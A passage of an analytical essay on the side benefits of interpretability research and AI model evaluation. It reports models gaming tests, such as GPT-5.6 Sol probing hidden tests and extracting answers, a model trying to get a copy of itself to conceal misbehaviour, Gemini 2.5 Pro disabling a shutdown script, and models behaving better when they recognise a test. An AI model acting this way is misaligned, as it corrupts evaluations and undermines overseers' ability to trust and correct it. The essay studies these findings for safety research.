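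Adjusting support gradually would suit string theory better than a single decision. Universities could hire fewer string theorists and more people working on rival approaches, and reverse this if someone found a feasible test. But a team that invents a new purpose after every failure is also responding to events, so a funder should look at what the team has given up as well as what it has added. Small adjustments can also let a failing programme continue for years because no single cut seems urgent, which is a reason to keep the fixed review date.

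## Interpretability research: what it yields if its main aim fails

Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside a trained AI model. In late 2025 one of the field's leading teams, at Google DeepMind, announced that it had given up its most ambitious aim, but argued that its skills and tools were still useful. If the cell simulation team said the same, a funder would want to know which of those skills and tools it would have developed without the original aim.

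Interpretability research exists because modern AI models are trained rather than written by hand. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well. When the model processes text, it computes further long lists of numbers, called activations, in one layer after another. Researchers can read all of these numbers but mostly can't tell what they mean.

### Two aims, and how far off they are

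The more ambitious aim of interpretability research is to reverse-engineer a model completely, so that a person could follow its computation like a well-documented program. A more modest aim is to understand a model well enough to judge whether it is safe, for example whether it is deceiving its users. This may be achievable even if complete reverse-engineering isn't.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes near-complete reverse-engineering of models as still far out of reach. Models seem to store more concepts than they have neurons, so a single neuron can help represent many of them. When researchers disable one component to find out what it does, others may compensate. Newer models also write out long chains of reasoning and use outside tools, which leaves much more to explain. In his introduction to an interview with Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind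 team, Robert Wiblin reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

A full explanation may still be possible, and Google DeepMind doesn't claim otherwise. Some sceptics argue that a network could hide deception as securely as a cipher hides a message. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* replies that such a network could exist in principle, but that ordinary training is unlikely to produce one. This reply seems fair, but it only removes a reason to put the chance of success at zero.

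There is more progress on the second aim. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe a new way to read the activations of Claude, a family of models made by Anthropic. For each layer they calculate

J = average of (∂h_final / ∂h)

where h is the list of activations at that layer and h_final is the list at the last layer. The derivative measures how much a small change in h would change h_final, both at the same point in the text and later on. The average covers 1,000 prompts, so that it reflects what the activations usually do. Multiplying a layer's activations by J, and then applying the model's normal output step, gives a ranked list of words that the activations make the model more likely to say. Gurnee and colleagues call this the Jacobian lens.

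When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", although neither word was in the prompt or the answer. In a model they had trained to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick". When they suppressed the activations that the lens can read, the model was still fluent but did worse at more complex reasoning, which suggests that these activations contribute to that reasoning.

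An auditor could use the lens to flag a possible problem but not to show that a model is safe, because it misses most of what the model represents. It finds only concepts that match a single item in the model's vocabulary, and its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Interpretability methods can also produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Changing the activations and observing the effect is a better check than reading them, but it can also mislead.

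### Chess lessons from AlphaZero

Interpretability research might, as a side benefit, let people learn things that a model learned first. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) showed that the program's activations contain many concepts that human players already use.

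In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that humans don't have. They compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred in a position with worse lines it had considered. Then they searched its activations for a pattern that involved as few activation values as possible and was consistently stronger along the preferred line.

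Researchers studying the chess program AlphaZero kept a pattern only if it passed two tests. It had to be teachable, meaning another AI program improved faster after seeing positions that illustrated it. It also had to be new, meaning it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones. In one position, most players would use a rook to attack the exposed enemy king, but AlphaZero moves its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board. Although the plan is slow and looks wrong, it is the only one that keeps the advantage.

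Four top grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts. They solved some puzzles unaided, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. According to the 2023 preprint, each saw 36 to 48 puzzles, and their scores rose by 42, 25, 16 and 6 percentage points.

The samples are small. If the puzzles were split evenly between the three stages, a gain of 6 points is one extra puzzle out of 16, and a gain of 42 is five out of 12. If gains and losses were equally likely, all four players would improve by chance one time in 16. Some of the improvement could also come from practice with this kind of puzzle. A summary on the website of Schut's research group at Oxford reasonably calls the study preliminary and the result a proof of concept.

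Schut and colleagues set out to learn from AlphaZero, and they did so without having to explain it completely. The knowledge they gained was the main aim of their study, but it is a side benefit for a funder who backs interpretability to make AI safe.

It is less clear whether the players would have learned as much without interpretability. People had already found patterns by studying AlphaZero's games, without looking at its activations. The grandmasters also learned from moves on a board, and interpretability only helped to choose the positions. A better test would include a second group taught from positions that a strong chess program had picked by its evaluations alone. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of any benefit from the lessons came from interpretability.

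Such lessons are also unusually easy to check in chess, because a program can score any move, and harder to check in biology. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude the raw sequence of a protein, and the lens showed that the model had identified the protein's function. This is informative about Claude, but it would add to biology only if biologists didn't already know the function and could confirm it. So the chess result is weak evidence that interpretability will produce discoveries in the laboratory sciences.

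### Tools that survived a disappointment

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite another model's activations as combinations of a few items from a large dictionary. Researchers hoped each item would match one concept, which would have made the whole model much easier to explain.

The team measured progress by how closely the rewritten activations matched the originals for a given number of items. The match improved but never came close to perfect, and nobody could say how much a slightly smaller error mattered. The practical results were more informative. The team had predicted that a classifier built on these dictionaries would handle unfamiliar data better, but this was mostly false. Using the dictionaries to remove knowledge from a model also worked poorly.

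But the dictionaries were good at revealing things nobody had thought to look for. For example, they helped researchers discover that models represent whether they can recall facts about a particular person or thing. This discovery is a side benefit because it remains useful even if the dictionaries never explain a whole model.

The most striking practical result has come from a simpler technique called steering. In its usual tests for harmful behaviour before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found a rate of 0%. But the model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it recognised one. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a pattern in the model's activations associated with this recognition. When the team used steering to subtract the pattern, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%.

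The subtraction itself may have caused some of the misbehaviour, if the pattern also carried other concepts. Google DeepMind doesn't think this happened, but says that it needs checking. Using the Jacobian lens, Gurnee and colleagues similarly found that removing the activations for words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes revealed malicious tendencies that were otherwise hidden. This makes the first result more credible, although both results come from the same company.

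Steering is a side benefit if the programme aims at complete explanation, since Lindsey's team understood very little of what was happening inside the model. The same result is a partial success if the aim is to judge safety. A defender of interpretability who doesn't specify the aim can count the result as either, or by accident as both.

The large effort on sparse autoencoders contributed little to this result. Lindsey's team got its best pattern by comparing the activations for a single pair of prompts, and the autoencoders' dictionaries did no better. The work still required knowing how to find and alter activations, and Google DeepMind can't think of another method that it would expect to work better here, so experience of working inside models seems hard to replace.

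### A concept borrowed from neuroscience

Gurnee and colleagues took their main idea from global workspace theory, which comes from research on the brain. The theory holds that many specialised processes run separately and outside awareness, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that the other processes can read. The activations that the Jacobian lens picks out have several of the same functions, in that the model can report them, reason with them and bring them up on request.

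So far, interpretability research has gained more from neuroscience than it has contributed to it. Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on its study, including Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped to develop global workspace theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they note that they exchanged several rounds of questions with Lindsey, and that the study changed partly in response.

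Neuroscience could gain from the exchange too. Researchers associate the workspace in the brain with loops that send signals back to earlier stages. The broadcasting that Gurnee and colleagues describe happens in a single forward pass, without such loops. If it does the same job, neuroscientists would have a reason to ask which parts of the theory are essential. They could also test ideas on a system where they can record every activation, which no brain scanner allows. These benefits don't require a complete explanation of Claude, but they would be hard to get without looking inside a model. Of the side benefits, this may be the hardest to get from other research, though it is also the least certain because the exchange is only months old.

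### Trained people

According to Wiblin, interpretability research grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has contributors from more than a dozen companies, universities and non-profit groups. If the main aim fails, these researchers will still know how to run experiments on models.

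Google DeepMind gives an example of what such people can do elsewhere. Its researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro work through maths problems and told it that it would be shut down before it finished. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script. This looked like self-preservation, but the model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When the researchers made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority, it always complied.

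The researchers solved this problem through their habit of testing several explanations of an odd result, without looking at any activations. Google DeepMind admits that interpretability researchers aren't the only people with this habit. A funder who wants that skill could hire experimental scientists from many other fields.

In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie worried that the field was attracting too many newcomers. At the end of one AI safety training programme in June 2023, 14 of the 16 research projects were on interpretability. Interpretability hackathons drew about three times as many people as hackathons on other subjects. Segerie thought that most newcomers would do more good elsewhere.

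His figures come from people who had already signed up for AI safety courses and events. Some of those who trained in interpretability would probably have gone into other safety research otherwise. The figures are weaker evidence about people who would never have considered AI safety without interpretability. Segerie himself used the subject to attract students, and later reported that his introductions to it drew more engagement than carefully prepared sessions on risks. He says several training programmes have broadened what they teach since 2023.

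### Help for people building stronger models

Insight into models can also help developers make them more powerful, which a funder worried about AI risk should count as a harm. The usual historical example starts with induction heads, which researchers at Anthropic described in 2021 and 2022. An induction head is a model component that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts the word that followed it. If "Ada Lovelace" appeared earlier in a text and the latest word is "Ada", the induction head makes "Lovelace" more likely to come next.

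At the end of 2022, Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues introduced H3, a design intended to process long texts with less computation than the transformer, the standard design for language models. They had tested earlier alternatives to the transformer on artificial tasks, including one based on induction heads. The alternatives were bad at recalling earlier words and at comparing words with one another, so the researchers designed H3 to do both.

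Segerie cites induction heads as proof that interpretability already helps developers, but elsewhere in the same essay he argues that interpretability deserves little credit for what people learned from them. Researchers could see models suddenly get better at copying by giving them random sequences to repeat during training, without looking inside the models. If so, a designer could have found the copying task the same way, and a funder who discounts the benefit because it could have been achieved without interpretability must discount the harm equally.

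H3 did not displace the transformer, and interpretability research has had only a mild effect on capabilities since then. In a later review of his essay, Segerie says he was probably wrong to expect useful interpretability results to boost capabilities much, though he wouldn't be very surprised if interpretability led to a new type of model that needed far less data.

In a newer case, Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour then improved even without interruptions. They describe this as a general way to shape what a model thinks. The experiment was about ethics, but a developer could presumably try the same method to improve a model's skills.

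This harm looks small so far, but it would probably grow if the research succeeded. A team that could fully explain how a powerful model works would also know a lot about how to build a better one. A funder will miss this harm if they include only the benefits of success in G and look for harm only among the by-products.

### What should guide the field

Segerie mainly objected in 2023 that people could achieve almost any practical goal better without interpretability. This applies the direct-route objection to a whole field. He thought, for instance, that testing a model's behaviour or reading its written reasoning would be an easier way to find out whether it deceives people. He also doubted that listing a model's features could show it to be safe, because a feature that detects guns doesn't make a model dangerous and a dangerous model may have no single dangerous part.

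In his later review, he still couldn't name a case outside toy problems where interpretability's methods beat ordinary ones at a practical goal. The steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 looks like such a case, but Google DeepMind classes it as using a model's internals, not as interpretability, because the purpose was to control the model rather than explain it. Whether it answers Segerie's objection depends on whether a funder meant to fund work on explaining models or on controlling them.

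Richard Ngo replied to the essay that nobody can list the uses of a major discovery in advance. Before people understood electricity, they couldn't have said what it would be good for. Ngo thought interpretability was the best route to a principled understanding of how these models work, and that this was reason enough to pursue it. But he agreed that too many junior researchers were probably choosing it.

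Ngo's argument is mostly about the main aim, though it can sound like an appeal to side benefits. The uses of electricity came from understanding electricity. Likewise, if interpretability never produces a principled understanding, there will be no unforeseen uses of that understanding. The argument is therefore a reason to make G larger, but it doesn't show that the research would be useful if its main aim failed. Segerie later conceded that he had been too dismissive of the indirect effects of understanding models better, which is also a point about G.

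Google DeepMind's interpretability team, by contrast, now starts from a safety goal and looks for a task on today's models that would show progress towards it. It tries the simplest methods first and turns to complicated ones only if those fail. In curiosity-driven work, it aims to explore for about two weeks before looking for a task that would confirm the findings. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) defends this approach with the Sonnet case, where simple steering worked better than complex methods.

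This change of aim looks honest by the standards a funder might apply to the cell simulation. The team admits that it has given up on complete reverse-engineering, says its progress was disappointing, and accepts comparison with cheaper methods.

The strongest criticism is that the new rules would exclude important science. One commenter on the announcement imagined Newton or Darwin having to explain, before developing his theory, how it would change the world within ten years. Google DeepMind accepts that undirected research might produce the biggest breakthroughs and wants some of the field to keep doing it. It argues that researchers do too much of this work because they enjoy it, though it admits that it finds it hard to tell how crowded ambitious reverse-engineering is.

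*The pragmatic interpretability trap* makes the more practical objection that if interpretability has to compete with simpler methods on every task, the work that performs best will survive, whether or not it helps anyone understand more. The experience with sparse autoencoders leaves this question open, because it shows only that one internal measure of progress was uninformative, and a better measure of understanding might have been informative. Google DeepMind suggests that researchers can test understanding directly by predicting what a small change to a prompt or to the activations will do.

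Lindsey's team doesn't fit neatly on either side. It explores freely until it thinks it understands something, then uses a practical task mainly to check the result. Google DeepMind considers the team unusually successful but doubts that most researchers could copy it. Potts, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, suggests that even someone who would rather wait should hope that somebody else will try for a deeper understanding. That is an argument for a mixed portfolio of research, which no one in this dispute really opposes, though they disagree about what the next researcher should do.

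The main arguments depend on different things:

| Argument for interpretability | What it rests on | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| A complete account of a model would let auditors rule out danger | Main aim of full explanation | Dangers that come from how harmless parts combine |
| Looking inside can expose hidden goals or awareness of a test | Main aim of judging safety | Reading the model's written reasoning works as well |
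| Understanding will have uses that nobody can foresee | Main aim, because the uses need the understanding | Slow progress towards understanding |
| Methods such as steering help with other safety work | Side benefit of trying to explain models | The methods would have appeared anyway |
| The field attracts and trains researchers | Side benefit | The same people would have joined other safety work |
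| People can learn from what a model knows | Side benefit for a safety programme | People learn as much from the model's behaviour |

### What the side benefits can justify

Interpretability research has side benefits, but they are a better reason to keep the researchers and redirect them than to continue the original programme. Methods for finding and altering activations already exist and would remain available if work on complete explanation stopped. A funder considering another year of that work should count only the benefits that year would add. Google DeepMind reasoned similarly about sparse autoencoders. It still considered them useful for discovery, but not useful enough to justify the effort the field was putting into them.

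The team's new rules have their own weakness, which is that researchers can choose the confirming task after they have explored. With enough possible tasks, a mediocre project will usually succeed at one, just as one could usually point to some by-product of the mediocre cell simulation. Comparing the result with simple methods helps, because a project then has to outperform them at something. It would help more if researchers named two or three possible tasks before exploring.

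A funder could also measure how much looking inside a model adds. Sam Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers tried to discover it. A funder could give many teams the same task and let only half of them see the activations. The difference in how often the two groups found the goal would directly estimate the benefit that other methods can't replace. The task would need careful design. In the original exercise, researchers also received the training data, which contained some obviously suspicious documents, so a good text search could provide much of the evidence they needed.

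## Evaluation of AI models: what testing teaches beyond the score

In most tests of AI models, evaluators give a model tasks and record what it does, without looking inside it. They usually turn the results into a score. Many use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. The main aim is to support a decision, such as whether a company can safely release the model. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* calls accurate measurement important for decisions under the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities.

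An evaluation can meet its aim even if the result is bad. It fails when the people making the decision can't rely on the result, or when the result is irrelevant to their decision.

A rough measurement is often good enough. METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a person would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350. The top of that range is nearly five times the bottom, but METR concluded that the model was a low-risk improvement on earlier ones. Presumably, either end of the range would have led to the same conclusion.

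### Three time horizons for one model

In June 2026 METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, and got three very different results. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes the test as a set of over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. The model cheated on some of them. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to learn about the hidden tests its answer had to pass. In another, it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer.

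| How METR treats the cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (the usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given, and beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

Counting cheating as failure may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success credits the model for work it didn't do. Excluding attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work, so it rules out very little.

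METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. It based its judgement that the model wouldn't enable fully automated AI research on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, so the time horizon contributed little to the judgement it was meant to support.

METR did learn how much cheating matters. The choice of scoring rule changed the estimated time horizon more than twentyfold, and METR detected more cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. These findings are side benefits, because the evaluation failed to produce a reliable time horizon. They are also useful to others who score models with hidden tests.

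Some of this would probably have come to light anyway. OpenAI monitors how its models behave inside the company, and it told METR about incidents, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. The comparison between models is harder to replace, because METR had already run many models on the same tasks.

METR finds the overt misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, since a company that notices and reports it would probably notice something worse. That depends on the worse behaviour being just as visible. METR says it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. A model that had really improved could look the same, and METR doesn't think an ordinary pre-release evaluation can distinguish the two.

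### Scoring a model by solving open problems

In September 2026, the research non-profit Epoch AI released FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark made up entirely of unsolved problems. A model can score only by producing new mathematics, which is an unusual by-product for a benchmark.

The problems in the FrontierMath Erdős benchmark come from a catalogue of questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Thomas Bloom, who runs the catalogue, picked 68 that he considered important and difficult (Epoch AI, *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). The main aim was to measure what models can do. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) cites Terence Tao's complaint that people announce AI's successes in mathematics but not its failures, so nobody knows the success rate. Each model gets one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours, and must write a proof or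 disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

In the official run, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems. Two older OpenAI models and two Anthropic models solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets and different setups. Astra solved 5 problems across all attempts, which cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the official run.

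The oldest of the five problems goes back to 1931, when Erdős was 18. Take a set of n positive whole numbers in which every selection of numbers has a different total. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 works, and so does 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number, N, can never be less than some fixed fraction of 2^n. Powers of two give a fraction of one half, and the best earlier construction gave about 0.22. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that for any positive ε, however small, some of these sets satisfy

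N ≤ ε × 2^n

Astra first found this disproof during the official run. It answered a question that had been open for 95 years, but it doesn't count towards the score. Epoch AI had set the budget before OpenAI published its prices, which turned out to be about twice as high as assumed. At the real prices the disproof cost $405, so Adamczewski and Bloom excluded it.

The new mathematics is a side benefit because the proofs would be correct even if the benchmark were a bad measure of mathematical ability. This benefit still depends on having a strong enough model. If Epoch AI had tested only the other four models, it would have learned about those models but not about Erdős's problems.

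It's less clear how much of this mathematics would have appeared anyway. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a page that tracks the results, lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from over 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. If AI companies will soon solve such problems themselves, an outside evaluation may only bring some answers forward by a few months. Someone who wanted only the answers also wouldn't have paid to run the four weaker models.

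Using unsolved problems also makes the score less informative, because the benchmark can't rank four models that all scored zero. Even Astra's lead could be partly luck. A model with a 2-in-68 chance on every problem would still score zero with probability

(66/68)^68 ≈ 13%

But the extra attempts make luck a less likely explanation. Astra solved one of its two problems in all six attempts and the other in all four, so an equally able model would rarely have failed on both.

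Mathematicians can't make full use of the proofs yet. Lean shows that they are correct, but Adamczewski and Bloom say that experts still have to work out which ideas are new and which are repackaged. Formal proofs can also be very hard to read. An earlier 18-page AI proof became 1.2 million lines when people translated it into Lean, mostly because it relied on a result that was not yet in Lean's library.

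### Models that recognise a test

Evaluators have also discovered, while measuring something else, that a model can notice it is being tested, which is a problem for their methods. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) recounts that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus began to reason about being in a test during an information-retrieval task. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) looked for similar remarks in tests of whether models exploit loopholes and found very few, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

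Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested evaluation awareness. According to Fortune (2025), it appeared in about 13% of transcripts from an automated assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model misbehaved more when Anthropic used steering to suppress this awareness. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that even then it was at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models, so awareness explained only part of its good behaviour.

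Evaluation awareness prevented one evaluation of Claude Opus 4.6 from reaching any conclusion. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received early versions on 24 and 26 January 2026, shortly before the February release. It found no serious misalignment, but the model frequently remarked that it might be in a test, so Apollo thought it would learn little without much more work. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Apollo says its testing shouldn't count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

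The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, spent three working days testing Opus 4.6. The model mentioned being in a test in 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for two earlier Claude models. But when the institute asked whether a single interaction was a test, Opus 4.6 recognised 45.5% of the tests, compared with 15% and 12.5% for the earlier models. Someone who counted only the models' remarks would have concluded that Opus 4.6 was less aware of being tested, although it was better at recognising tests.

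Researchers now study this gap directly. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined six models whose inner workings are open to outside researchers. They used 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt mentioned a real user and the other an AI evaluator, and calculated

v = average of (h_user − h_evaluator)

where h is the list of activations at the end of a prompt. The further a new prompt's activations lie in the direction of v, the more it resembles real use. At the best layer of every model, this measure ranked a real conversation above a test prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test prompts showed no sign of awareness, and the measure was a poor guide to which answers did. The test prompts came from a benchmark and the others from real chats, so the measure may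 also be picking up differences in style.

The evidence on whether evaluation awareness changes models' behaviour is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites several studies that link awareness to safer behaviour, and one that finds at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls awareness the blind spot of any behavioural test.

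Discovering evaluation awareness was a side benefit of the early evaluations, but several groups noticed it independently, so no single evaluation deserves much of the credit. For Heidari and colleagues, findings about awareness count as primary value.

### Lessons from broken benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI selected in 2024 from real repairs to open-source software. A model reads a description of a bug and changes the code, which must then pass tests that the model can't see. By early 2026 the best score was 80.9% and progress had slowed, so OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations.

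OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of its models hadn't reliably solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%. Most often, the tests required details that the problem description didn't mention. One test expected a function called get_annotation, so a correct repair that used any other name would fail.

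That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If nobody could solve any of them without inside knowledge, the highest score possible without it would be about 84%, only slightly above what models had already achieved. Any further gains might come largely from having seen the answers. OpenAI also found evidence that models had seen them. When it used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some problems.

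OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Later that year, it audited SWE-bench Pro, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. Models had gone from solving 23.3% of the 731 public tasks to solving 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks were broken, models that scored 80.3% must have passed some of the broken ones, which was possible because some tests accepted incomplete repairs.

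OpenAI concluded that people should write tasks specifically for benchmarks, because programmers' old discussions and tests rarely form a clear, self-contained problem. Tests should accept every correct solution and reject shortcuts, and designers should keep the answers out of training data. These lessons are a side benefit for the people who built the benchmarks, whereas the auditors' main aim was to find the flaws.

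A lesson is useful only if someone applies it, though. The February audit had already identified overly strict tests and incomplete descriptions, yet the benchmark that OpenAI recommended as a replacement had the same faults.

Testing can also have smaller practical benefits. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that the center found faults in the software it used to run the benchmark and shared its fixes.

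### Benchmarks as training targets

Publishing a benchmark also gives developers something to train on. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the company trained Claude Opus 4.5 on the public training and test sets of ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles, and reported its score on a separate, semi-private set. Although the model hadn't trained on those puzzles, it had trained on others of the same kind, so it may have done better than it would on an unfamiliar kind.

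Developers can also use a benchmark to find and correct their models' weaknesses. This is usually helpful, but a test of dangerous skills could help someone train a more dangerous model. As with other harmful knowledge, a funder should subtract the added risk from the value of the evaluation.

Using unsolved problems only temporarily prevents models from training on the answers, because later models may learn the solutions once someone publishes them. Epoch AI addresses this by excluding problems solved before a model's training data ends and comparing all models on the rest. With 17 problems solved, a future comparison might have only 51 left.

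Evaluations can create other risks. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software used to evaluate it. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such access to influence its results, but didn't consider this a significant risk for Opus 4.6. In 2026, some test runs also affected organisations that had no part in the tests.

### Is a score that won't last worth having?

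Models are quickly outgrowing benchmarks. Anthropic says Opus 4.6 did so well on its current cybersecurity tests that the tests can no longer track progress. For automated AI research, Anthropic could easily rule out its next risk level if a model scored below certain thresholds, but Opus 4.6 had roughly reached them. The company therefore had to rely mainly on staff impressions, including a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher.

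A score that will be obsolete in six months can still support a decision next week. The problem is that the cost of the evaluation is then spread over fewer decisions. Suppose an evaluation costs 30 points and adds 10 points of value to each release decision it informs. If it informs n decisions and has side benefits worth S, its value is

V = 10n + S − 30

If the test informs six decisions, it is worth 30 points without any side benefits. If models become too capable for it to be useful after two decisions, it loses 10 points unless the side benefits make up the difference.

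In theory, side benefits can justify a short-lived evaluation. But a company deciding whether to release a model can't learn from a new proof whether the model is safe. If the company treats an uninformative score as reassurance, the harm could easily outweigh the side benefits. People choosing an evaluation to guide a decision should therefore consider only those that would inform it, and use side benefits to choose among them.

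Evaluations built for science give researchers more freedom. No particular release depended on FrontierMath Erdős or the study by Heidari and colleagues, so the researchers could choose tasks partly for what people would learn from them after the models were out of date.

| | Built for a decision | Built for science |
|---|---|---|
| What people need from it | A result they can act on in time | A result that others can check and build on |
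| If the result is inconclusive | The decision lacks support | The reason may be worth studying |
| If models outgrow it | Evaluators need a new test before the next decision | The results still record what earlier models could do |
| Weight of side benefits | Useful for choosing among tests that inform the decision | Can be a main reason to choose one test over another |

The side benefits of testing should last longer than the score. A proof lasts indefinitely, and a lesson about test design remains useful as long as people build similar tests. But evaluators can learn little about Opus 4.6's successors from the fact that it mentioned a test in 2.3% of interactions.

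Evaluators can get many of these benefits without choosing a different test if they keep full transcripts of what the model did and have people read them. A score alone wouldn't have shown METR how GPT-5.6 Sol got its answers. Like the old pulsar recordings, transcripts may also help answer questions nobody has asked yet.

Publishing the transcripts is harder, because they contain tasks that later models could learn from, and companies share some information with testers only in confidence. OpenAI had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication, although METR says this review didn't change any of its conclusions. A reasonable compromise is for evaluators to publish their methods and lessons immediately and release the tasks once nobody needs them for testing.
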